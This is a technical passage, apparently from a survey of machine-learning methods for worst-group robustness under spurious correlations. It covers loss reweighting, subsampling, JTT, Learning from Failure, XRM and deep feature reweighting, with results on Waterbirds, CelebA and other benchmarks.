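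Zhai and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to θ. The weights change only the proportions of that combination, so θ can move from its starting point only in directions that the n training inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that θ can reach fits all n labels. ERM and any reweighting that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end at the same point if they start from the same place. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

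The result extends to fully connected networks whose width goes to infinity. Such a network behaves like a linear model on features fixed by its random initialization. With an L2 penalty, if the training loss still falls below some small ε, the network's outputs differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most the order of √ε. The penalty therefore has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can have much effect. In the digit experiment, a penalty of 0.1 changed nothing, but with a penalty of 10 the three methods reached different parameters.

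The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper claims more than its proofs support. Group DRO improved on ERM on Waterbirds even though both networks fit the training set. The theory describes infinitely long training, but actual runs stop. It also does not cover networks that learn new features during training, because features stay fixed in the infinitely wide networks it analyzes. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limits but add that reweighting has brought little improvement on realistic benchmarks, even with early stopping.

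### Why stopping early helps

If weights affect how fast a network learns but not where it ends up, they should help most early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, the large from the small by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all these distinctions by step 70.

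A simplified model in which the feature vector of each training example is a free parameter explains the order. The time it takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly the labels express it. If the large classes are R times the size of the small ones, that number is about √R times larger for a distinction between two large classes than for one between two small classes. With R = 10, ERM learns the distinction between large classes roughly three times as fast. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size cancel the gap exactly, so all the distinctions take about the same time to learn. ERM and weighted training end at the same solution.

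This is a model of rare classes. In a dataset like Waterbirds, the rare groups are those where a feature that predicts the label for all the other examples predicts the wrong one. A further question is why the solution at the end of training should rely on that feature.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues studied this in a 2020 paper using a linear model whose inputs have three parts. The core feature is the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise. The spurious feature is the spurious attribute, also +1 or −1, plus separate noise. The rest is a long vector of pure noise. In very high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score and barely affects the others. A classifier can therefore memorize any single training example, meaning that it uses the example's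 noise vector to classify it correctly.

Maximizing the margin is equivalent to finding the shortest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and each memorized example makes θ longer. A separator that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, so its squared length grows with their number. One that relies on the core feature has to memorize every example whose core feature is too noisy, which is a constant fraction of the training set.

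Suppose there are 200,000 majority examples and 100 minority examples, the core feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature has almost no noise. The core feature then points to the wrong label in about 16 percent of all examples, or roughly 32,000. The spurious feature points to the wrong label only in the 100 minority examples, so the shorter θ uses the spurious feature.

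Sagawa and colleagues prove that upweighting minority examples can make no difference once a model fits its training set. They assume at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, at least 100 minority examples, enough noise in the core feature, very little in the spurious one, and a long enough noise vector. Under these conditions, the maximum-margin separator has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. Training leads to this separator with or without upweighting, so the bound holds either way. Without the noise vector, the model cannot memorize examples, and upweighting gives a worst-group error below 1/4 in the limit of a very large training set.

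The theorem's conditions are extreme compared with Waterbirds, where the majority outnumbers the minority by only 19 to 1. Simulations with a 90 percent majority gave a similar but milder result. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55 percent. Large models did better than small ones on the worst group when Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, made the spurious feature noisier than the core feature, or replaced the spurious feature with noise. In these simulations, large models did badly only when the minority was rare and the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature.

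On real images, too, larger models trained with upweighting had a lower average error and a higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6 percent of its worst test group, while networks wide enough to fit the training set misclassified more than 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6 percent for the best small model and 42.4 percent for the best large one.

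The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a frozen network trained on ImageNet, not on Waterbirds images. Those features must already have contained information about the birds, or the small model could not have done so well. The large models had access to at least as much of this information but used it less, entirely because of the weights they placed on the features.

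It is less certain that noise explains why real networks rely on proxies. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a network could favor a proxy over a perfectly reliable core feature because the core feature is more complex. In the toy example by Idrissi and colleagues, the core feature is almost noiseless, but the model favors the proxy because the core feature has a small scale. In all of these cases, it is easy for the model to memorize a few exceptions.

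### Why discarding examples works

Subsampling can change the maximum-margin separator because it changes which points are in the training set, but upweighting cannot because it keeps the same points.

In the example with 200,100 training points, the two minority groups have 50 members each, so subsampling leaves four groups of 50. A classifier that uses the spurious feature still has to memorize 100 exceptions, but one that uses the core feature now has to memorize only about 32 noisy examples instead of 32,000, so the core feature now requires less memorization.

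Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a 3.4 percent subsample of CelebA and got a worst-group error of 15.1 percent and an average error of 11.1 percent. The best upweighted network, a small one trained on all the images, had errors of 25.6 and 11.3 percent. With subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. Byrd and Lipton had seen a similar contrast a year earlier. When they removed images of one class, their network predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss to offset the imbalance did not correct this.

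Unlike subsampling, upweighting therefore needs strong regularization. Sagawa and colleagues tried L2 penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 100 on large linear models. Subsampling gave reasonable worst-group errors at most settings, and ERM gave poor ones at all of them. Upweighting did best with a penalty strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training set. But the penalty did not always cancel the effect of model size. On CelebA, a small network still did better than larger ones under a penalty of 0.1.

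### Losses that keep weights effective

Discarding over 95 percent of the data is a serious drawback, so several researchers have looked for ways to fit all of it without losing the effect of the weights. Wang and colleagues argue that the weights stop mattering because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, not because the model is large. They replace that tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss falls roughly as 1/m^α for large margins m. With an exponential tail, a weight of 9 is equivalent to subtracting a fixed 2.2 from the margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow. With a 1/m tail, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 9, whether the margin is 3 or 300.

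For linear models and separable data, gradient descent on this loss provably converges to the direction that minimizes Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^α, where mᵢ is the margin of example i for a θ of length 1. The limit therefore still depends on the weights wᵢ. In the two-point example with α = 1, the limiting threshold is 0.25 for equal weights, 0.64 when the negative point has a weight of 9, and −0.13 when the positive point has a weight of 9 instead.

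The best weights are surprisingly large. For two clusters of data, one with τ times as many training examples as the other, Wang and colleagues prove that a weight of about τ³ on the smaller cluster makes the test error shrink toward zero as the sample grows. A tenfold imbalance needs a weight of about 1,000, while the usual formula gives 10. The maximum-margin separator has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting. In experiments that included CelebA, their weighted loss had a test accuracy up to 9 percentage points higher than weighted cross-entropy.

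Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and change the margin. Their vector-scaling loss for an example in group g is

ω_g × log(1 + e^(−Δ_g × m + ι_g)),

where m is the margin. The factor ω_g is an ordinary loss weight. The term ι_g shifts the margin by a constant, and like a weight it stops mattering as margins grow. The factor Δ_g multiplies the margin, and its effect lasts. For linear models, training converges to the shortest θ for which Δ_g × m is at least 1 on every example, so a group with half the Δ gets twice the margin. If the negative point in the two-point example has a Δ of 1/2, the limiting threshold moves from 0.5 to 1, which is twice as far from the negative point as from the positive one.

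Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyzed this loss on data with a core and a spurious feature, similar to the model of Sagawa and colleagues. They set each group's Δ in proportion to its size. In the range of problems they consider, the worst-group error then goes to zero as the dimension grows, however unequal the groups are and even without regularization. With only weights and constant shifts, the error can stay above a fixed level. The proof assumes a linear classifier, a core feature at least as strong as the spurious one, and more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. The last assumption is severe, but Behnia and colleagues think it is an artefact of the proof.

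So a model can fit its training set perfectly and still do well on the worst group. These results concern simplified linear settings, and choosing Δ or the tail adds hyperparameters to tune, but they show that fitting the training data is not itself the problem.

### Regularization without weights

Strong regularization alone doesn't steer a model toward the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies unweighted linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature and the spurious feature is correlated with it. With more examples than dimensions and no penalty, the model on average does not rely on the spurious feature. With an L2 penalty it does, and the reliance grows with the penalty over a wide range, which includes the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test error.

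A penalty on the sum of squared weights spreads weight across correlated features, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. Suppose the core and spurious features both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. Without a penalty, the regression weights on the core and spurious features are 1 and 0. They are about 0.73 and 0.23 with a penalty of 0.1, 0.37 and 0.28 with a penalty of 1, and 0.085 and 0.075 with a penalty of 10. By the measure that Bombari and Mondelli use, reliance on the spurious feature has fallen at a penalty of 10, but only because all the outputs have shrunk. The spurious weight is then larger relative to the core weight than at any of the smaller penalties.

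They also prove that a random-feature model with far more parameters than examples makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with an L2 penalty, even when the random-feature model is trained without a penalty. Adding parameters can therefore increase reliance on the proxy, just as a penalty does. This fits the earlier result on Waterbirds, where a strong penalty without group DRO lowered the worst group's accuracy.

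### When strong regularization is needed

Loss weights need a strong penalty or early stopping to keep their effect when the model is large enough to fit every training example, the loss has an exponential tail, and training would otherwise drive the loss close to zero. The penalty is strong enough if it keeps the training loss well above zero, and its size has to be found by tuning. Training accuracy is a less reliable guide, since the heavily penalized classifier in the two-point example gets both points right under every weighting in the table.

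Loss weights work on their own when a model is too small to fit its training data. They also work for a linear classifier when the training classes overlap, as they often do when only the last layer is retrained on plenty of data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the best choice of weights in that setting. Subsampling, polynomial-tailed losses and margin factors work even when the model fits all its training data, but all three still need group labels.

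## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group DRO, like any other method that balances the groups directly, needs a group label for every training example. That means labeling 4,795 backgrounds for Waterbirds and checking every comment for mentions of eight identities for CivilComments. Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, replaces these labels with the mistakes of an ordinary classifier.

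### Training twice

JTT has four steps.

1. Train an identification model by ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect every training example that this model misclassifies. These examples form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each member of the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model on the new training set by ERM.

With λ = 1, the final model is an ordinary ERM model. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 on both text datasets. On the image datasets, JTT did best with the same strong L2 penalties that group DRO needed.

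Training of the identification model has to stop early because a model that fits its training set makes no errors there. The error set would then be empty, and JTT would reduce to ERM. Stopping too soon also produces a less informative error set. When Liu and colleagues trained the identification model for between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high only between 40 and 60.

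Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, found that groups inferred from training errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 79 percent on Waterbirds with exactly the right stopping point and 68 percent without early stopping. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, add that such methods can't repair a finished model without access to its whole training process.

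### What the errors reveal

JTT assumes that a network learns the spurious feature before the core feature. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed this order on images of handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own color. The loss on images with the usual color fell quickly to zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only once the other loss was near zero. A network stopped between these two drops misclassifies the exceptions, so its errors help identify images with misleading colors. The errors don't show whether the network's features lack information about the digit or the network just gives that information too little weight.

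The order in which a network learns the core and spurious features depends on which is easier to learn. When Nam and colleagues trained a network to name the digit, with color as the spurious feature, it got 50.3 percent right on images where the two were unrelated, against 96.4 percent for a network trained without the correlation. When they swapped the roles and had the network name the color, both networks got about 100 percent right. If the core feature is easier, a network's early errors reveal little about the spurious feature, but the correlation also does little harm. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* describes JTT's assumption as highly nontrivial and lacking theoretical justification.

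### Results on the four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, group DRO, and two other methods that use no group labels in training, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 75.9 / 96.0 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
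| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 64.4 / 82.5 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 68.0 / 82.0 | 70.2 / 80.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 60.5 / 92.5 | 58.8 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

JTT closes 75 percent of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, 81 percent on CelebA, 48 percent on MultiNLI and 95 percent on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure is less impressive than it looks because, as Liu and colleagues note, simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO there.

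With a wider hyperparameter search, Idrissi and colleagues brought ERM to within two points of JTT on both image datasets. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different protocols, but careful tuning may give ERM much of JTT's gain on these datasets.

### Inside the error set

On Waterbirds, the error set contains 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, the worst group. This group makes up 19.1 percent of the error set, compared with 1.2 percent of the training data. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each of the other groups is, so we can estimate how many images from each group are in the error set and how often the final model trains on each group per epoch.

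| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images per epoch with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

The identification model misclassified only about half of the 240 minority images, along with 136 waterbirds on water, whose background should have helped. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since only 23 percent of the training images show waterbirds. So the errors reflect both the model's reliance on the background and how rarely it predicts "waterbird".

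This mixture seems to work because it makes the background a poor predictor of the type of bird, as the last column shows. In the original training set, 85 percent of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2 percent of the birds on land. In the upweighted set, the figures are about 67 and 56 percent.

If the waterbirds on water are dropped from the error set, only 13 percent of the birds on water are waterbirds, so a water background becomes evidence for a landbird. When Liu and colleagues dropped them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. It fell to 75.9 percent when they used group labels to upweight only the true minority images. On CelebA, upweighting only the minority images gave 57.2 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for JTT, but the "minority" images there include the non-blond women, the largest group.

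Liu and colleagues then replaced every member of the error set with a random image from the same group. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, which suggests that JTT works by changing the proportions of the groups, and that it matters little which images it picks within a group. The test is weaker for the worst group, waterbirds on land, because the error set already holds 49 of its 56 images, so any random 49 will be mostly the same ones. The swap replaced most of the 136 waterbirds on water, which were drawn from 1,057.

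*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) supports the same conclusion for methods that retrain only the last layer. Its experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, and retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data.

The error sets of the other datasets also contain many examples that do not break the usual correlation. On CelebA, roughly three quarters of the error set are blond women, who follow the correlation but belong to the rarer class. On CivilComments, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity are less than a tenth as common, so JTT is in effect balancing the classes. On MultiNLI, where JTT gains least, the worst group makes up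 2.2 percent of the error set and 1.0 percent of the training data.

### Learning from Failure

A year before JTT, Nam and colleagues introduced Learning from Failure, which trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network minimizes the generalized cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93 percent of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20 percent, so the network learns mostly from examples it already fits well.

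The other network, meant to be free of the bias, minimizes cross-entropy with each example weighted by

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased),

where the two terms are the networks' current losses on that example. If the debiased network has a loss of 0.7 on two images, and the biased network has a loss of 0.01 on one and 3 on the other, the weights are about 0.01 and 0.81.

With 99 percent of the digits in their usual color, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on balanced test images from 50.3 to 74.0 percent. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9 percent, no better than standard training. An ordinary network eventually learns to recognize the digit's shape to some extent as well as its color, so its losses no longer distinguish the digits in unusual colors from the rest. JTT also uses an ordinary network to find errors,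 but stops training it early to avoid this problem.

### CVaR DRO and recomputed error sets

CVaR DRO is a form of distributionally robust optimization that minimizes the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. It needs no group labels. If α is close to the size of the smallest group, the objective is an upper bound on the worst group's loss. Like JTT, it upweights examples that the model handles badly, but it reselects them at every step.

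CVaR DRO's choice of examples is unstable. On Waterbirds, worst-group images made up between 1 and 10 percent of its high-loss fraction during training, compared with 19 percent of JTT's fixed error set. At some points, CVaR DRO upweighted as few as 20 percent of the worst group. On CelebA, it upweighted 13 percent of the blond men, while JTT upweighted nearly 95 percent.

To test whether recomputing was the cause, Liu and colleagues modified JTT to replace the error set every K epochs with the final model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1 percent for K = 10, 72.1 for K = 20, 86.8 for K = 30 and 88.6 for K = 50, compared with 86.7 for a fixed set. Updating every 10 or 20 epochs clearly lowered accuracy. The smaller differences may be noise, since *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues,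 2026) cites repeated runs of JTT that varied by about 3 points.

Liu and colleagues do not establish the cause. A likely explanation is that upweighting removes the signal it depends on. Once the final model classifies the waterbirds on land correctly, they leave the error set and lose their extra weight, and the background becomes a useful cue again. The remaining mistakes come from a model that relies less on the background, so they are less useful for identifying rare groups. Group DRO also updates its weights at every step, but it assigns them to whole groups and carries them over between steps.

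### Errors with other causes

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong. Flipping 10 percent of the Waterbirds labels at random produces about 480 mislabeled images, twice the number of minority images. In results that Jo and colleagues cite, JTT's worst-group accuracy falls from 84.6 percent with the original labels to 56.5 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped, 6.0 percent with 20 percent flipped, and 2.7 percent with 30 percent flipped.

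Jo and colleagues weight each training image by how well its features match a set of group-labeled validation images of the same class, rather than by its loss. Most of these validation images come from the rare groups. The matching uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement. Because many similar training images share the same few reference images, common kinds of image get low weights. This method reached 90.9 percent on the original Waterbirds labels and 85.3 percent with 30 percent of the labels flipped.

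An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that methods that amplify presumed minority examples also amplify poisoned examples that an attacker has planted in the training data. In one case this raised the attack's success rate from 0 to over 97 percent. Defenses that remove suspicious examples also discard real minority examples, which in one case lowered group robustness from 55 to 41 percent.

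### Group labels in the validation set

The main objection to JTT is that it still needs group labels, though for tuning rather than training. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ, the learning rate and the L2 penalty by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, most of the gains disappeared. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent under each rule.

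| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

All the figures for average tuning are below the 72.6 and 47.2 percent of the ERM models in the earlier table, but those models were tuned for worst-group accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select weaker penalties and longer training, and loss weights stop mattering under those conditions.

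The validation set can be small. JTT reached 86.9 percent on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 images), but only 76.0 percent with a twentieth, which would contain six or seven waterbirds on land. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that with so few minority examples, an extensive search may select a model that gets them right by chance. Even a small set requires someone to know the spurious feature, and identifying it may be the hardest part in practice.

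Most later methods also need group-labeled validation data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) lists several methods that still use such data, including JTT and automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which weights examples by their loss but retrains only the last layer. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) objects that researchers evaluate many such methods as if every relevant group were known in advance. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final checkpoint, even for methods designed to work without group labels.

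Pezeshki and colleagues tried to remove the need for group labels with cross-risk minimization (XRM). XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, and checks each one's mistakes on the other half, whose labels it cannot have memorized. When a network confidently gives one of these examples the wrong label, XRM usually replaces the true label with the wrong one for the rest of training, which pushes both networks further toward the spurious feature. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 leads to replacement 80 percent of the time. XRM picks its settings by the number of replaced labels, so it needs no stopping rule or group labels. After training, it puts every example that either network gets wrong in one inferred group and the rest in another.

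Group DRO with these inferred groups averaged about 80 percent worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks, the same as with human labels. Class labels alone gave about 67 percent. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, where XRM with group DRO averages 83.1 percent and JTT, which uses group labels for validation, averages 79.0. The inferred groups don't suit every method. When Pezeshki and colleagues used them for subsampling on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 44.6 percent, compared with 71.1 with human labels.

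Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, look for a spurious feature by comparing the training set with a second dataset, which needs no labels but must have different group proportions. They train a classifier whose output agrees with the label in the training set but agrees with it to a different degree in the comparison set. A core feature would keep the same relation to the label in both.

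Other recent methods give up some accuracy or have little evidence behind them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a fully trained network to find minority examples, so it needs no early stopping. Retraining with the groups it inferred raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, even though it flagged about twice as many examples as there were minority images. That result comes from one dataset and one random seed. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses neither group labels nor retraining, and it reached 63.8 percent on Waterbirds and 53.8 percent on CelebA.

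A validation set can also provide information about the groups without any group labels. Jo and colleagues tested a version of their method that ignores the validation group labels and tunes for average accuracy, and it still reached 89.3 percent on Waterbirds. But the Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so average accuracy on it already penalizes a model that relies on the background.

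Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a small set of group-labeled examples can be used to retrain the last layer of an ERM network, which is a more direct use than tuning and requires no error set.

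## Deep feature reweighting: retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, uses group labels to fit a new last layer to a network that has already finished ordinary training, and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. So when DFR raises worst-group accuracy, the extractor's output must already have contained information that the old last layer did not use.

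### Decodable, weighted and used

A core feature can be decodable from a network, carry weight in its last layer, or drive its predictions, and each has its own test. The extractor from earlier has one entry, b, for the bird and another, g, for the background, each either +1 or −1.

A decodable feature may have no effect on the predictions. If the last layer computes 0×b + 2×g, b doesn't affect the output, but a new linear classifier could still identify the bird from b.

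A feature carries weight if changing it changes the score. Suppose the last layer computes 1×b + 2×g, where b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Replacing a landbird on a lake with a waterbird raises the score from 1 to 3. The prediction is "waterbird" both times because the background adds or subtracts 2 and the bird only 1.

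A feature drives the prediction if changing it changes the predicted class. With 2×b + 1×g, the bird does this in every image.

Whether a feature drives the prediction also depends on the rest of the image. Suppose the last layer again computes 1×b + 2×g, and we replace the lake with plain grey, so that g is 0. The score is now b, so the bird alone determines the class, although the weights haven't changed. Changing the image is a much better test of a feature's influence than reading the last layer's weights, because an entry with a weight of 10 that varies by only 0.01 barely moves the score.

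### Birds without backgrounds

Waterbirds images are composites, so the scenery is easy to remove. Kirichenko and colleagues put the same birds on a uniform grey background and used these images to test ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s that had been trained on the usual composites. The background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 percent of the training images, depending on the training set. They also tested a network trained only on birds on grey.

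They also reversed the task, so the network had to name the scenery, and the bird became the spurious feature. The test images without the spurious feature then showed only scenery. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Naming the bird, ordinary images | Naming the bird, grey background | Naming the scenery, ordinary images | Naming the scenery, no bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
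| 50% matching | 91.9 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| 95% matching | 73.8 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 93.1 |
| 100% matching | 38.4 | 94.0 | 36.1 | 92.7 |
| Core feature only | 75.2 | 95.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |

The network trained without any minority images classifies only 38.4 percent of its worst group correctly on ordinary images. When the background is replaced with grey, it gets 94 percent right, about as many as the network trained on balanced data. It does this with its original last layer, so that layer must already use the bird features, although the background features outweigh them on ordinary images. If the layer ignored the bird, the network could only guess once the background was removed.

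The results are nearly the same when the task is reversed. Networks trained to classify the background rely on the bird when the bird is the spurious feature, which is evidence against the common idea that image networks have a built-in preference for backgrounds.

The network in the bottom row was trained only on birds against grey, so its training images from this dataset contained no correlation with scenery. Yet it scores 75.2 percent on ordinary images, hardly better than the 73.8 percent of the network trained at 95 percent correlation. Some of the errors on ordinary images therefore probably come from scenery that disturbs the scores without any learned association with the label. Birds don't have the same effect on a network trained on scenery alone, which still scores 91.8 percent when a bird is pasted into the picture.

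None of this shows whether the networks learned about birds from Waterbirds or from ImageNet. Blanking out part of an image can also mislead, because the blank may resemble one value of the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues raise this problem for the Dominoes images, which stack one picture on top of another, and it is one reason they also measure what a newly fitted linear classifier can recover.

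### Logit additivity

A logit is the last layer's raw score for a class. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a Waterbirds network's logits for three versions of each test image: the composite, the bird alone and the scenery alone. The composite's logit was close to the sum of the other two, a pattern they call logit additivity. The bird's logits tracked the composite's more closely than the scenery's did.

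A linear last layer adds up the contributions of its inputs, but that doesn't guarantee additivity, because the extractor could have an entry that is active only for a waterbird on water. That entry would add to the composite's score but not to the score of either partial image. Additivity suggests that such entries matter little on Waterbirds, and that the network processes bird and background more or less separately until the last layer combines them. The scatter plots show only an approximate match, and they cover a single dataset, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

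If the contributions add, new last-layer weights can correct a wrong prediction. The invented numbers below describe an image of a waterbird on land, and a positive total means "waterbird".

| What the entry detects | Value | Old weight | Old contribution | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A waterbird's bill | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| A landbird's feet | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
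| Trees | 3 | −1.2 | −3.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Open water | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | −2.2 | | 2.2 |

With the old weights, the bird contributes 1.4 and the trees −3.6, so the network predicts "landbird". On a grey background the trees would contribute 0 and the total would be 1.4, giving the right answer, as in the grey-background test. The new weights double the bird's contribution and cut the trees' contribution to a sixth, so the total is positive even when the image contains trees.

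### The procedure

DFR finds such weights by fitting them to data in which the background does not predict the type of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues use the following procedure for the benchmarks.

1. Train a network on the whole training set by ERM, without group labels, reweighting or early stopping.
2. Freeze the extractor, run the group-labeled validation set through it, and store the output vectors.
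3. Standardize each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both computed on the retraining set.
4. Subsample the groups at random to the size of the smallest, which gives a balanced retraining set.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the standardized vectors.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are ten fits, each on a new random draw, and average their weights.

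DFR averages the weights of the ten classifiers to form the new last layer. Because the classifiers are linear, this gives the same scores as averaging their scores, without enlarging the network. Averaging lets DFR use more of the examples in the larger groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 85 percent with a single fit and 88.6 percent with the average of three.

With two classes, step 5 finds the weights w and the bias c that minimize

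(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + c))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where zᵢ is the standardized vector of example i and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The L1 penalty λ Σ |wⱼ| costs the same for every unit of weight, however small the weight already is. An entry that would lower the loss by less than λ per unit of weight therefore gets a weight of exactly zero. An L2 penalty costs almost nothing near zero, so it tends to leave many small weights in place.

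The L1 penalty matters because there is so little data. On Waterbirds, each fit uses about 500 images, but the extractor's output has 2,048 entries. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9 to 87.7 percent on Waterbirds and from 88.3 to 86.0 percent on CelebA. These drops are smaller than the one group DRO suffers without strong regularization, presumably because DFR subsamples.

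The only setting to tune is λ, the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer on half of the validation set for each of seven values of λ, choose the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit the layer on the whole validation set.

Standardizing keeps the weight penalty from favouring entries with a large scale, which need only small weights to move the score. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) work out this effect for the L2 penalty in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A direction in which the extractor's output has a variance of 100 can move the score as much as a direction with a variance of 1, with a hundredth of the penalty. If the spurious feature lies along directions of large variance, as it often seems to, the penalty pushes the classifier toward using that feature.

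Standardizing removes differences in scale between individual entries, but correlated entries can still combine into directions with large variance. Whitening also removes the correlations, so every direction has the same variance. When Holstege and colleagues whitened the vectors before fitting DFR's last layer, worst-group accuracy improved on Waterbirds but did not change significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI.

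The effect was much larger when they refitted the last layer with balanced classes but no group labels. In that setting, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 over standardizing. The background still correlated with the label in the refitting data, so these gains show that a sizeable part of the failure on Waterbirds comes from how the penalty interacts with feature scale. But whitening helps only when the spurious feature has the large variance, and it gave no significant gain on MultiNLI.

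### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. DFR replaces the last layers of the ERM networks listed. The group DRO figures are the same as in the earlier comparison with JTT.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
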